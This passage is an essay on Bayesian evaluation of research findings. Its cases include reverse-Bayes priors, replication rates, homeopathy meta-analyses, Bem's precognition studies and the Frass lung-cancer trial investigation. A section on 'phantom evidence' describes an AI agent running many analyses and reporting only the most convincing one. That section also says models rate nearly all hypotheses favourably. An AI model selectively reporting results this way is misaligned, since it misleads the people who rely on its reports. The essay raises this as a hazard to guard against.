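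Ioannidis replied that the formula works for any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 anyway. A stricter threshold helps only up to a point, because the likelihood ratio approaches 1/u, where u is the bias, as both kinds of chance error shrink towards zero. A finding can be more likely true than false only if u is smaller than the prior odds, R. That means u has to be below 0.11 for a claim with a 10% prior, and below about 0.0001 for one that starts at 1 in 10,000, such as homeopathy in the earlier examples.

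This limit applies to some kinds of bias but not others. Someone who drops a few patients to get a p-value from 0.08 to 0.04 could rarely get it to 0.00001 that way, so this sort of bias should matter less as results get stronger. Fraud can produce any p-value, and so can broken blinding if the trial is large enough. An agent with a very strong result should therefore worry less about flexible analysis and more about whether the data are genuine and the design is sound.

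Goodman and Greenland also warn against penalising a study twice for the same thing. When researchers search thousands of genes for a link, each gene already has a very low prior. Adding a large bias term, u, because they searched so many genes penalises the study again for the size of the search, unless they did something else wrong as well.

The two sides also disagreed about popular fields. Ioannidis argued that the more teams work on a question, the less likely a finding is to be true. Goodman and Greenland answered that a single positive study is equally strong evidence however many other studies exist. The disagreement is mostly about how the reader came across the study. Suppose ten teams independently test the same false claim. The chance that at least one gets a positive result is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. If the claim is true, at least one positive result is almost certain. The likelihood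 ratio is therefore about 2.5 for a reader who knows only that some team got a positive result, but 16 for a reader who picked one team in advance and then saw that team get one. An agent that searches the web is usually closer to the first reader, because negative studies are harder to find.

### Estimates from published results

Statisticians have since tried to use published p-values to estimate the share of findings that are false. If a treatment does nothing, every p-value is equally likely, so half of its significant results fall between 0.025 and 0.05. Real effects mostly produce smaller p-values. If 10 of 100 significant results lie between 0.025 and 0.05, then at most about 20 of the 100 should be false.

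Jager and Leek, in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true* (2013), used p-values from the abstracts of leading medical journals to estimate that 14% of the significant results were false. The estimate depends on which results get published. Cao, Yi and Habiger, in *Sensitivity Analysis for False Discovery Rate Estimation with Published p-Values* (2026), re-estimated the rate for one of the journals, *The Lancet*. They estimated that about 19% of its significant results were false if all significant results were equally likely to be published, and about 30% if results with p-values below 0.025 were two and a half times as likely to be published as those just above it.

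Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, instead estimated the highest share of false findings that the data allow. They collected p-values from trials published since 2000 in five major journals. About 70% of the results in the abstracts were significant, but after correcting for selective publication, they estimated that only 30% of all tests were significant. If 100 tests give 30 positive results, the worst case is that every real effect came out positive and all 70 negative results came from false claims. At a significance threshold of 0.05, 95% of false claims test negative, so 70 negative results imply about 73.7 false claims on average. About 3.7 of those came out positive, which is a little over 12% of the 30 positive results. Their full estimate was 13%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 21%. With a threshold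 of 0.01, the estimate fell to about 4%.

This estimate is close to the 15% that Ioannidis gave for good randomised trials, although Schimmack and Bartoš present it as evidence against him. It provides little evidence about exploratory epidemiology or small laboratory studies, where Ioannidis expected most of the false findings. These methods also miss an important kind of error because they assume that a useless treatment produces evenly spread p-values. If patients can tell who is getting the real pill, a useless treatment may reliably produce very small p-values, and the methods will count those results as true.

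Estimates for psychology vary much more. Cao and colleagues cite one of 17.7%, based on p-values from 35,515 papers, and another of about 49%, based on 70 significant findings that other researchers had tried to replicate. In a larger project across the social and behavioural sciences, 49% of 164 papers replicated by the usual criterion, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). That rate depends on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) compares thirteen definitions, which give rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

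A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. Schimmack and Bartoš suppose that 14 of every 100 significant medical results are false and that repeat studies of the other 86 have 75% power. About 21 of the true findings would then fail to replicate, along with 13 of the false ones, so most failures would involve true findings. (They put the share at 44%, but their other figures imply about 62%.) Classifying findings as true or false also ignores the size of the effect. In the social science project, the typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10, so some effects may be real but too small to matter.

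An agent can use these figures, but the 13% applies to trials that have already come out positive. If the agent starts from an 87% chance that a trial's finding is true, and then multiplies the odds by 16 because the trial was positive, it counts the result twice. The 13% is also an average over treatments that mostly seemed worth testing to the doctors who ran the trials, so it is a poor guide to a remedy that contradicts chemistry.

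### Working backwards from the conclusion

When nobody can agree on a prior, a reader can run the calculation in reverse and ask what prior the result would need in order to be convincing. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, trace this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1950. It only requires rearranging Bayes' rule:

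required prior odds = target posterior odds / likelihood ratio

A 95% posterior probability is equivalent to odds of 19:1. With a likelihood ratio of 16, reaching those odds requires prior odds of 19:16, or a prior probability of 54%. The table gives the required priors for a positive trial with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, at four levels of Ioannidis's bias term.

| Bias (u) | Likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes | Prior needed for 50% | Prior needed for 95% |
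|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 64% | 6% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 39% | 15% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 28% | 22% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 22% | 28% | 88% |

Even without bias, a reader has to think a treatment more likely than not to work before one such trial can make them 95% sure that it does. A result that only just reaches significance requires an even higher prior, which Colquhoun calculates as 87% for a p-value of exactly 0.05.

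Good's own example was telepathy. Someone guesses a series of random digits from 0 to 9, and each correct guess is ten times more probable if telepathy works perfectly than if it doesn't exist. Three correct guesses are therefore 1,000 times more probable, so anyone whose prior odds were below 1 in 1,000 can still think telepathy less likely than not. After 20 correct guesses, only someone with prior odds below 1 in 10^20 could. Good used such imaginary results to help people discover their own priors. A sceptic who would become undecided after seven correct guesses has prior odds of about 1 in 10 million. The calculation leaves out the possibility of a trick, which most people would suspect well before the twentieth digit.

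An agent can report the prior that a conclusion requires without adopting it. Some statisticians regard the method as cheating because a reader could choose whatever prior leads to the conclusion they want, and adopting the required prior for that reason would be cheating. But the statement "This trial makes the remedy more likely than not only if you gave it at least a 6% chance beforehand" is accurate for believers and sceptics alike, as long as they accept the likelihood ratio. Someone who believes in the remedy then has to explain why a prior of at least 6% was reasonable. The agent should still give its own estimate, because many readers won't know whether 6% is high or low for a substance diluted until none of it is left.

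### When convincing results are cheap

An agent may also have to judge findings that it or another AI system produced. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that generative AI makes convincing results weaker evidence. Developers train these systems to produce plausible output, which the systems can often do whether or not a claim is true. With a good method, a true claim already yields a convincing result almost every time, so the likelihood ratio depends mainly on how often false claims yield one, and AI increases that rate.

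Reconstructing what a person is seeing from their brain activity provides an example. An image generator produces a realistic picture even when the brain data contribute almost nothing. If a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90%, realism has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. Suppose instead that a judge has to use the reconstruction to pick the picture the person saw out of 100 candidates. The judge might succeed 90% of the time with a genuine reconstruction and 1% with a spurious one, which gives a ratio of 90. The second test provides stronger evidence from the same reconstruction because a spurious one usually fails it.

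They also give a numerical example in which a true claim yields a convincing result with probability 0.9. The system could produce a million outputs, so an observer may assume that a false claim had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a convincing one. In practice the outputs cluster around a few typical patterns, as if there were only 50 options, and a false claim looks convincing one time in 50. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 / 0.02, or 45.

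Now the system runs 20 analyses and reports the best. A false claim has a 0.98^20, or about 67%, chance of failing all 20, so it produces at least one convincing result 33% of the time. The ratio drops to 0.9 / 0.33, or 2.7. A convincing result from a single analysis would raise a claim with a 10% prior to 83%, but the best of 20 raises it to only 23%. The observer who assumed a false positive rate of one in a million believes the ratio is 900,000 and is almost certain the claim is true. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the gap between the evidence an observer perceives and the evidence that exists *phantom evidence*.

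These numbers are illustrative. In Ioannidis's model, a bias term of about 0.32 would raise the chance of a false positive from 2% to 33%. The selection problem is much older than AI, but 20 analyses might take a researcher weeks and an agent a few minutes, and the agent's final report may include only one of them.

The proposed remedy is to measure how often the whole procedure produces a positive finding when there is nothing to find. An agent could shuffle the labels in its dataset to remove any real relationship, then repeat every step, including choosing the best analysis. If 33 out of 100 shuffled datasets yield a convincing finding, the chance of a false positive is about 33%, whatever the reported p-value. Asking a second model to grade the write-up is no substitute if that model is given only the write-up and tends to miss the same errors. The problem mostly disappears for mathematical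 proofs that a computer can check, because a false statement should never pass, however plausible it looks.

### Hypotheses and findings from AI systems

The PPV of AI-generated findings also depends on how many of the hypotheses are true to begin with. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the puzzles behind recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked them to propose hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. The preprints' authors then rated a selection of these for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, on scales from 1 to 9. 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

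The raters considered hypotheses in the social sciences least probable, although the differences between fields were small. They also gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that resembled their own, which could reflect either sound knowledge or attachment to familiar ideas. Because these ratings are opinions on a nine-point scale, they can't be converted into a base rate, but they are a reason not to assume that AI hypotheses are equally good in every field.

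The models almost never proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, but in 90.6% of those cases no model did. Models were also poor at screening ideas. When Bao and colleagues asked three of them to rate hypotheses, the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, including ideas that the scientists had rated harshly. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. A research system that relies on such a model to discard weak hypotheses will probably test many of them, which keeps its base rate of true hypotheses low.

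KOSMOS is an AI system that searches the literature, analyses datasets and proposes findings on its own. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) rechecked three of its hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation by comparing the genes KOSMOS had chosen with genes chosen at random. They judged one hypothesis false, one uncertain and one well supported in part.

The false claim was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps protect against cancer. Data from four cell lines showed a weak relationship in the opposite direction, and 76% of random gene sets showed a relationship at least as strong.

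The uncertain one was a set of 12 genes meant to predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. In 248 patients, higher scores were associated with more recurrences (conventional p = 0.007). But 37% of random 12-gene sets showed an association at least as large, so a reader who relied on the p-value would have greatly overestimated the evidence from the size of the association. The set did rank patients by risk better than about 98% of random sets, so it may contain some real information.

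The third hypothesis named two genes that would predict how breast cancer cells respond. One did no better than many random genes. The activity of the other, CDO1, correlated at 0.70 with part of the response across 16 cell lines, and only 39 of 10,000 random genes did as well. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this a well-supported discovery, but its strength depends on how KOSMOS found the gene. If KOSMOS chose CDO1 for biological reasons and then checked the correlation, 39 in 10,000 is impressive. If it searched thousands of genes for a high correlation, it was bound to find one like this, and comparing that gene with random genes does not correct for the search. The audit used the same data as KOSMOS, so it cannot rule out a chance correlation, but a test on new cell lines could.

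Three hypotheses are also far too few to estimate a PPV. If one of the three holds up, the true rate for such a system could be from about 1% to 91%.

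## Why can repeated positive results leave a claim improbable?

If a remedy does nothing, an honest trial of it has a 5% chance of coming out positive. Two independent trials will both be positive about once in 400 attempts, and three about once in 8,000, so luck soon becomes an unlikely explanation for a run of successes. But we would also expect such a run if the trials shared a mistake, if the failures were never published, or if the results were fraudulent. Readers who initially thought any of these more likely than the remedy working may still be right to think so after ten positive trials.

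Some of the mistakes are hard to detect from the published paper. Mukerji and Ernst (2022), in *Why homoeopathy is pseudoscience*, imagine a trial in which the remedy beats the placebo on one symptom at six weeks and at no other time. If the researchers present that symptom at six weeks as the outcome they had set out to measure, the paper reports a significant result and the abstract looks normal.

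### Three explanations for a telepath

In *Probability Theory* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes analyzed a telepathy experiment from the 1940s. The mathematician S. G. Soal asked Gloria Stewart to guess which of five cards another person was looking at. She got 9,410 of 37,100 guesses right, nearly 26 standard deviations above the roughly 7,420 expected by luck. The probability of getting that score by luck is around 10^−139. If telepathy raised her chance on each guess from 20% to about 25%, the probability of exactly that score is about 0.005.

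Anyone who considers only luck and telepathy has to conclude that Stewart was telepathic, because a likelihood ratio of 10^136 outweighs any reasonable prior. Jaynes did not conclude this, because he also considered the possibility that someone had cheated or made a serious error. The priors below are only for illustration.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
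| Luck | about 99.9% | about 10^−139 | effectively 0 |
| Trickery or error | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 | 99.9% |
| Telepathy | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.1% |

The score has made telepathy a thousand times more probable than it was. But trickery began a thousand times more probable than telepathy and predicts the score equally well, so it is still a thousand times more probable. Another 37,000 guesses under the same conditions would not change that ratio or make telepathy any more probable. That would take a test in which telepathy would produce a high score and trickery would not.

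Before the experiment, nobody would have bothered to list fraud by Soal, a respectable mathematician, as a possibility. In 1978 Betty Markwick found signs that he had altered the records of a similar series of experiments with another subject, Basil Shackleton.

### Hume's witness and Price's newspaper

David Hume made a related argument about miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, Hume would ask whether it was more probable that the witness was lying or mistaken, or that the man had revived. He argued that testimony could establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. In Bayesian terms, the probability of getting such a report when nothing happened has to be lower than the prior probability of the event.

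Richard Price, who had edited Thomas Bayes's essay for publication, replied in *Four Dissertations* (1767) that people often believe reports of very improbable events, and are right to. Readers believe a newspaper that prints the winning lottery number, even though the chance of a misprint is far higher than the one-in-a-million chance that a given ticket wins. Hume wrote to Price that the argument was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid".

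The arithmetic supports Price. Suppose there are a million tickets and the newspaper prints the wrong number 1% of the time. If ticket 482,113 won, the newspaper prints that number 99% of the time. If another ticket won, the newspaper prints 482,113 only if it makes an error and the wrong number happens to be that one, which has a probability of about 1 in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million, which raises the odds that ticket 482,113 won from one in a million to 99 to 1.

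Now suppose a friend who holds ticket 482,113 tells you it has won, and that one in a hundred losing ticket-holders would falsely claim to have won. A newspaper's misprint could be any number, but every false report from this friend would name the same ticket, so the likelihood ratio is only about 100. With the same prior as before, the chance that the ticket won is about 1 in 10,000.

Price was right that a report of an improbable event can be credible, and an agent should not reject a report merely because the event was improbable. Hume's comparison still applies to the friend's report. Most trials of implausible therapies are more like the friend's report than the newspaper's, because the people who run them often believe in the therapy, and their mistakes will tend to favour it.

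Charles Babbage, who designed early computing machines, argued in *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837) that enough independent witnesses could outweigh any improbability, provided that each told the truth more often than not. If each would back a false story 1% of the time and a true one 99% of the time, agreement among five has a likelihood ratio of nearly 10 billion. But this holds only if the witnesses are independent.

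### A flaw that every trial shares

Suppose there is a 5% chance that all trials of a useless remedy have the same flaw, and that the flaw makes every one of them positive. Perhaps the remedy tastes slightly different from the placebo, so that patients can tell which they have. If there is no shared flaw, each trial has the usual 5% chance of a false positive. To keep the sums simple, let a remedy that works always produce a positive trial. After n positive trials in a row:

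likelihood ratio = 1 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05^n)

| Positive trials in a row | Ratio with no shared flaw | Ratio with a 5% chance of one | A 1% prior becomes | A 1 in 10,000 prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.3 | 9.4% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 400 | 19.1 | 16.2% | 0.19% |
| 3 | 8,000 | just under 20 | 16.8% | 0.20% |
| 10 | about 10 trillion | just under 20 | 16.8% | 0.20% |

If the chance of a shared flaw is 0.05, the likelihood ratio can never exceed 20, because 1 divided by 0.05 is 20. The ratio is almost that high after the second trial, and the other eight barely raise it. A long enough run of successes can overcome Ioannidis's bias term, u, because it affects each trial separately, but no number of trials can overcome a flaw they all share. To be 95% sure of a claim that started at 1 in 10,000, a reader needs a ratio of about 190,000, and so must believe that the chance of a shared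 flaw is below about 1 in 190,000. I doubt anyone could honestly say that about a whole medical literature.

With realistic trials, further positive results can even weaken the case for the remedy. If trials have 80% power and the flaw would also affect trials of a working remedy, the likelihood ratio for the remedy peaks at about 13 after two positive trials and falls to 3 after ten. It falls because ten sound trials of a working remedy would all be positive only about 11% of the time, while ten flawed trials would all be positive every time.

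A trial can get past the limit if bias is unlikely to explain a positive result. *Against all odds* (Cukaci, Freissmuth and colleagues, 2020) describes one from Nuremberg in the 1830s. Johann Jacob Reuter, a leading homeopath, had told a critic that if the critic tried extremely diluted salt, he would feel its effects. A local society filled 50 vials with the salt preparation, made to Reuter's prescription, and 50 with melted snow. It shuffled the vials, recorded their contents on a sealed list, and gave the vials to volunteers. Of the 50 people who reported back, eight had noticed something unusual, five after the salt and three after the melted snow. Eight reports are too few to rule out a small effect, but Reuter had promised an obvious one. If the trial had succeeded, bias in favour of homeopathy would have been a poor explanation, because a homeopath had specified the remedy and his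 critics had organised the test.

### Precognition

In *Feeling the Future* (2011), the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In the first, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture. The computer chose the position only after they had guessed. The students were right 53.1% of the time with erotic pictures and did no better than chance with other pictures. In two other experiments, students saw a list of words, recalled as many as they could, and then practised some of them. They had recalled more of the words they later practised than of the words they didn't.

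Bem, Utts and Johnson (2011) objected in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* that Wagenmakers and colleagues had found most of this evidence weak only because of a badly chosen prior. They meant the assumption about how large the effect would be if precognition existed, which is needed to calculate a Bayes factor, and not the prior probability that precognition exists. The prior that Wagenmakers and colleagues used gives a 57% chance of an effect bigger than 0.8 standard deviations in either direction, and a 6% chance of one bigger than 10. (The difference in height between men and women is a bit under 2.) Bem's effects averaged only about 0.2, so this prior put most of its probability on effects much larger than his. With a prior that favoured small effects, Bem, Utts and Johnson calculated a combined Bayes factor of about 13,700 to 1 for precognition.

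They were right that nobody expects an effect of 10 standard deviations, and the choice of assumptions matters a lot. Rouder and Morey analysed the same experiments in 2011 with yet other assumptions and got a ratio of about 40 for the most favourable set of pictures.

Taken at face value, the ratio of 13,700 would raise a reader's probability for precognition from 1 in 10,000 to 58%. A reader who started at 10^−20, the prior Wagenmakers and colleagues had suggested, would still be almost certain that precognition doesn't exist. But the ratio compares precognition only with luck. If the first reader allows a 5% chance that Bem's way of running and reporting experiments would produce this many successes without precognition, the ratio can't exceed 20, and the 58% falls to at most 0.2%.

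Bem's paper itself gave grounds for that suspicion. Wagenmakers and colleagues pointed out that the first experiment had tried several kinds of picture, which gave Bem several chances to find a positive result. Francis (2012) estimated in *Too Good to Be True* that even if the effects were real and as large as Bem reported, experiments with his sample sizes would succeed as often as his did only about 6% of the time.

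Other teams tried to repeat the word-recall experiments. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012) found no effect in three attempts with 150 people in total. Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012) ran seven experiments with 3,289 people and found an average effect of 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. But Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2015) pooled 90 experiments on precognition from 33 laboratories and reported a small average effect of 0.09, with a Bayes factor of about 5 billion in its favour.

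A Bayes factor of five billion should convince nearly anyone if the 90 experiments were independent and clean, but a later test suggests that they weren't. Kekecs and colleagues (2023) ran the Transparent Psi Project, in which supporters and critics of parapsychology first agreed on how to repeat the curtain experiment. The software sent each result to a public record as it came in, so nobody could drop disappointing sessions. The 2,115 participants made 37,836 guesses, and 49.89% were right. The standard error is about a quarter of a percentage point, so Bem's 53.1% is about 12 standard errors above that result, and even 51% would be more than four above it.

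Supporters had accepted the design beforehand. If believers can dismiss a failure under those conditions by saying that sceptical experimenters somehow suppress the effect, it is hard to see what result could count against precognition.

### What the pooled homeopathy trials show

Homeopathy has a far larger set of trials, and several teams have combined them in *meta-analyses*, which average results across trials. Meta-analyses usually report effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.3 means that patients given the remedy ended up 0.3 standard deviations better off, on average, than those given the placebo. Effects below 0.4 are conventionally considered small.

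In the comparison that sceptics cite most often, Shang, Egger and colleagues (2005) matched 110 homeopathy trials with 110 trials of conventional drugs for the same complaints. In both sets, smaller and lower-quality trials showed larger benefits. Among only the large trials of better quality, the effect size was about 0.07 in the eight homeopathy trials, which chance could easily explain, and about 0.30 in the six conventional ones. The team concluded that homeopathy's results were compatible with placebo effects.

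The researchers had expected this. *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment* (Hamre, Glockmann and colleagues, 2023) quotes their assumption that poor methods and biased reporting could explain the homeopathy results. It also notes that 21 of the homeopathy trials met the quality standard, compared with only nine of the conventional ones. Lüdtke and Rutten (2008) reanalysed all 21 and found an effect of about 0.15, which was barely significant. So the negative finding depended on cutting the 21 trials to the eight largest. Preferring large trials is reasonable, because a small trial needs a big effect to reach significance and may go unpublished without one. But the eight largest trials don't rule out an effect of 0.15.

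*Randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials of non-individualised homeopathic treatment* (Mathie, Ramparsad and colleagues, 2017) reviewed trials in which every patient in the homeopathy group got the same remedy. Mathie worked at the Homeopathy Research Institute in London and one co-author at a German foundation for complementary medicine, while others were statisticians at the University of Glasgow. Of 75 trials, they rated 49 at high risk of bias, 23 as uncertain, and three as reliable. An earlier review by Mathie and others, *Randomised placebo-controlled trials of individualised homeopathic treatment* (2014), covered trials in which homeopaths chose a remedy for each patient.

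The table gives every effect in standard deviations, with odds ratios converted by dividing their logarithms by 1.81. Positive numbers favour homeopathy.

| Set of trials | Number | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues, large and better quality | 8 | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.24 |
| The same review, all of better quality | 21 | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.29 |
| Individualised remedies, all | 22 | 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.36 |
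| Individualised remedies, reliable | 3 | 0.38 | 0.08 to 0.67 |
| Same remedy for all, all | 54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.44 |
| Same remedy for all, adjusted for publication bias | 54 | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| Same remedy for all, reliable | 3 | 0.18 | −0.09 to 0.46 |

The strongest evidence for homeopathy comes from three reliable trials of individualised remedies. The review that includes them found a slightly smaller effect in trials at high risk of bias than in the rest, the opposite of what bias should produce, and no visible sign of missing negative trials. But the p-value for the three reliable trials was about 0.013, which limits the likelihood ratio to about 22 by the minimum-Bayes-factor formula. That would raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 to at most about 0.2%.

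The three reliable trials in the 2017 review show very little, though they are often cited as a failure for homeopathy, because the interval includes both zero and the full 0.33. The small number of reliable trials carries more weight. Researchers with ties to homeopathy found only three out of 75 that they could rely on, and if they were biased, one would expect them to find more.

Hamre and colleagues then reviewed six meta-analyses, including these, and judged the evidence for individualised homeopathy to be of high quality. Three of the five authors worked at an institute at Witten/Herdecke University, and one of the three also held a post in the university's department of anthroposophic medicine, a movement that uses homeopathic preparations. A fourth worked at the body that sets American standards for homeopathic drugs. All five meta-analyses that averaged the results of all their trials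 favoured homeopathy. Four of these also analysed high-quality trials alone, and three of the four still favoured homeopathy in those trials.

The six reviews share much of their evidence. They cover 182 different trials, of which 94 appear in more than one review. One of the three that "still did" is Shang's, which Hamre and colleagues counted as positive because they used all 21 better trials. Another is a 1997 review by Linde and colleagues, who later published an analysis that weakened their conclusion. An agent that finds these six favourable reviews therefore has something much closer to one or two independent confirmations.

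Luck is not a serious explanation for the positive results in homeopathy trials. Counting each trial once for every review it appears in, 113 of 310 significantly favoured homeopathy and only one significantly favoured the placebo. If the remedies did nothing and researchers reported everything, about eight trials should significantly favour each side. Either homeopathy has some effect or something is systematically wrong with the trials, and a low p-value for the pooled result doesn't help to decide between these explanations.

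Hamre and colleagues offer evidence against the second possibility. When assessed with the same tool, the trials in Mathie's reviews were about as good as those in ordinary Cochrane reviews, with around 60% at high risk of bias in both. This is a fair reply to the claim that homeopaths run unusually bad trials, but it doesn't defend the result, because an ordinary amount of bias is enough to mislead when the prior is very low.

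There is also some direct evidence of selective reporting. In *Assessing the magnitude of reporting bias in trials of homeopathy* (2022), Gartlehner and colleagues compared publicly registered trials with unregistered ones. The unregistered trials showed an effect of about 0.53, and the registered trials showed an effect of 0.14 (interval −0.07 to 0.35). The intervals for the two groups overlap, but the difference is in the direction selective reporting would produce. Citations can be selective too. Cukaci and colleagues describe a laboratory study that appeared to show an extremely diluted salt changing the light given off by irradiated ice. By 2020 that study had 169 citations, while a later study that failed to confirm the result had 21. An agent that ranks sources by citations would probably find the first study and miss the second.

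Meta-analyses can also be wrong. Retraction Watch's *Paper on homeopathy for ADHD retracted for ‘deficiencies’* (2023) reports that a journal retracted a meta-analysis favouring homeopathy for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder more than a year after critics first complained.

These arguments rarely account for differences in dilution. Mukerji and Ernst explain that after 12 hundredfold dilutions, a remedy probably contains none of the original substance. In the 2017 review, 29 of the 75 trials used only remedies diluted at least that much, and 39 used only less diluted ones, which could still contain some. The objection from chemistry is much stronger against the 29 than against the 39, so a single prior for "homeopathy" doesn't fit all 75 trials.

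### A field with nothing to find

In *Homeopathy can offer empirical insights on treatment effects in a null field*, Sigurdson, Sainani and Ioannidis (2023) assume that homeopathy does not work and use its trials to measure bias. A *null field* has no effects to discover, so any average benefit in its published trials must come from bias. Across 50 placebo-controlled trials from highly cited meta-analyses, the average effect was 0.36 in favour of homeopathy. The result favoured homeopathy in 80% of the trials, and 25 of the 50 contained common statistical errors.

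If homeopathy doesn't work, then trials of a useless treatment can show an average effect of 0.36, which is respectable in much of medicine. A new therapy with the same average in similar trials could therefore be useless too.

*Uncovering null effects in null fields* (Erdfelder, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain the 0.36 with a model whose only unknowns are the true effect and the proportion of results that get published only if they are significant. Fitted to the same 50 trials, the model estimated the true effect at 0.05, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.16.

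Selection can create an effect of this size. If many trials each give a useless remedy to 25 patients and a placebo to another 25, their results will scatter around zero with a standard error of about 0.28. A trial then needs a difference of about 0.55 to be significant, and the trials that are significant in the remedy's favour will average about 0.66. If half of the published trials were published only because they were significant in the remedy's favour, and the other half average zero, the published average will be 0.33.

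Taken literally, the explanation requires a huge number of hidden trials. In Shang's review, 40 of the 110 homeopathy trials significantly favoured the remedy. Only 2.5% of honest trials of a useless remedy would do so by chance, so getting 40 would take about 1,600 trials, nearly 1,500 of them unpublished. I find that very hard to believe. But researchers can select results without hiding whole trials. If a team tests a useless remedy, measures 20 unrelated outcomes and writes up the best, it has about a 40% chance of reporting a significant benefit from a single trial. The model applies to results rather than whole trials, so it can cover this kind of selection too.

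Homeopaths can object that this reasoning is circular. The figure of 0.36 measures bias only if homeopathy has no effect, which is what the trials were meant to test. A homeopath can interpret the 0.36 from these 50 trials as the effect of the remedies, so Sigurdson's study doesn't count as evidence against homeopathy.

It is easy to make this circular argument by accident. Erdfelder and colleagues recommend using null fields to validate corrections for bias, since a good correction should bring homeopathy's effect to zero. They also say their corrected estimate supports the claim that homeopathy is a null field. Either use is reasonable on its own, but someone who trusts the correction because it gives zero for homeopathy can't then use that zero to show that homeopathy doesn't work.

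Supposing that the remedies are useless, to work out what the trials would then look like, is not circular, because the denominator of any likelihood ratio requires supposing that the claim is false. The calculation needs an estimate of bias that doesn't depend on the disputed result. One such estimate comes from the gap between registered and unregistered trials, and another from the exaggerated effects in small trials of conventional drugs.

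The sceptics' prior also comes from outside the trials. Cukaci and colleagues argue from physics that the network of bonds between water molecules rearranges itself within about 50 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). Some homeopaths think the remedy leaves its trace in this network. Cukaci and colleagues add that the water already contains traces of substances such as arsenic, which homeopaths claim to be diluting away. A chemist could call homeopathy a null field on these grounds without reading a single trial, though whether the grounds justify so much confidence is a separate question.

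Some reviewers avoid the prior altogether. *Homeopathy—a therapeutic option for medical practice?*, a German review, finds no valid evidence of an effect beyond placebo and adds that reaching this conclusion doesn't require discussing implausibility. This answers the charge of circularity, but it makes the conclusion depend on which trials the reviewers trust, and Hamre and colleagues trusted more of them.

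In the title of a letter responding to Sigurdson's study, Jonathan Davidson, one of Mathie's co-authors, asked whether homeopathy is a null field or effective psychotherapy (Davidson, 2024). Long, sympathetic consultations may well help people, but in a properly blinded trial the placebo group gets them too, so the consultations can't explain why the homeopathy group did 0.36 better.

### The lung cancer trial

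The trial by Frass and colleagues shows how probable these rival explanations are before and after an investigation. Suppose a reader in late 2020 gives homeopathy a 1 in 10,000 chance of prolonging the lives of these patients. The reader also thinks that one trial in 100 has a serious hidden fault, such as manipulated data, that would produce a positive result as reliably as a working remedy. The result was about 16 times more probable given a hidden fault or a working remedy than by luck. The reader should then give luck about 86%, a hidden fault 14% and the remedy 0.14%. A hidden fault was therefore 100 times more probable than a working remedy even before anyone had made an accusation.

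Norbert Aust, a retired engineer in Germany, and Viktor Weisshäupl, a retired anaesthesiologist in Austria, compared the paper with the trial's public registration. Retraction Watch reports that the protocol was dated January 2011 but went online only in July 2019, and that it named a version of the statistics software that did not exist in 2011. The number of patients, the exclusion criteria and the follow-up time also differed between documents. In *A thorough analysis of Prof M Frass recent homeopathy trial*, a 2021 post on Edzard Ernst's blog, Aust and Weisshäupl judged it "much more plausible" that someone had left out patients who did badly than that the trial was sound.

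If a misdated protocol is, say, 100 times more likely in a manipulated trial than in an honest one, finding one raises the probability of a hidden fault from 14% to about 94%. This evidence would count just as much against a trial of an ordinary cancer drug.

The Medical University of Vienna asked the Austrian research-integrity agency to investigate. In its 2022 report, the agency cited the altered plan and excluded patients, and called the survival data "fully implausible" and compatible with someone having selectively deleted records. It also rejected the description of the trial as double-blind and noted that stage IV lung cancer patients in the homeopathy group had reported a better quality of life than the general population. According to The Skeptic's *Research into homeopathy*, the agency's annual report says that its commission inspected original documents on site and substantiated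 the suspicion of falsification, fabrication and manipulation.

*The Oncologist* published an expression of concern in October 2022. In September 2024 it issued a long correction instead of a retraction, stating that the omissions did not affect the results. An accompanying editorial expressed hope that laboratories might find anticancer compounds in the remedies. In *Joint statement to Retraction Watch*, Aust, Weisshäupl and Sitte (2025) complain that the journal accepted the paper within twelve weeks and never published the critical letter they sent in May 2021. Retraction Watch says that the retraction came after the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, became involved.

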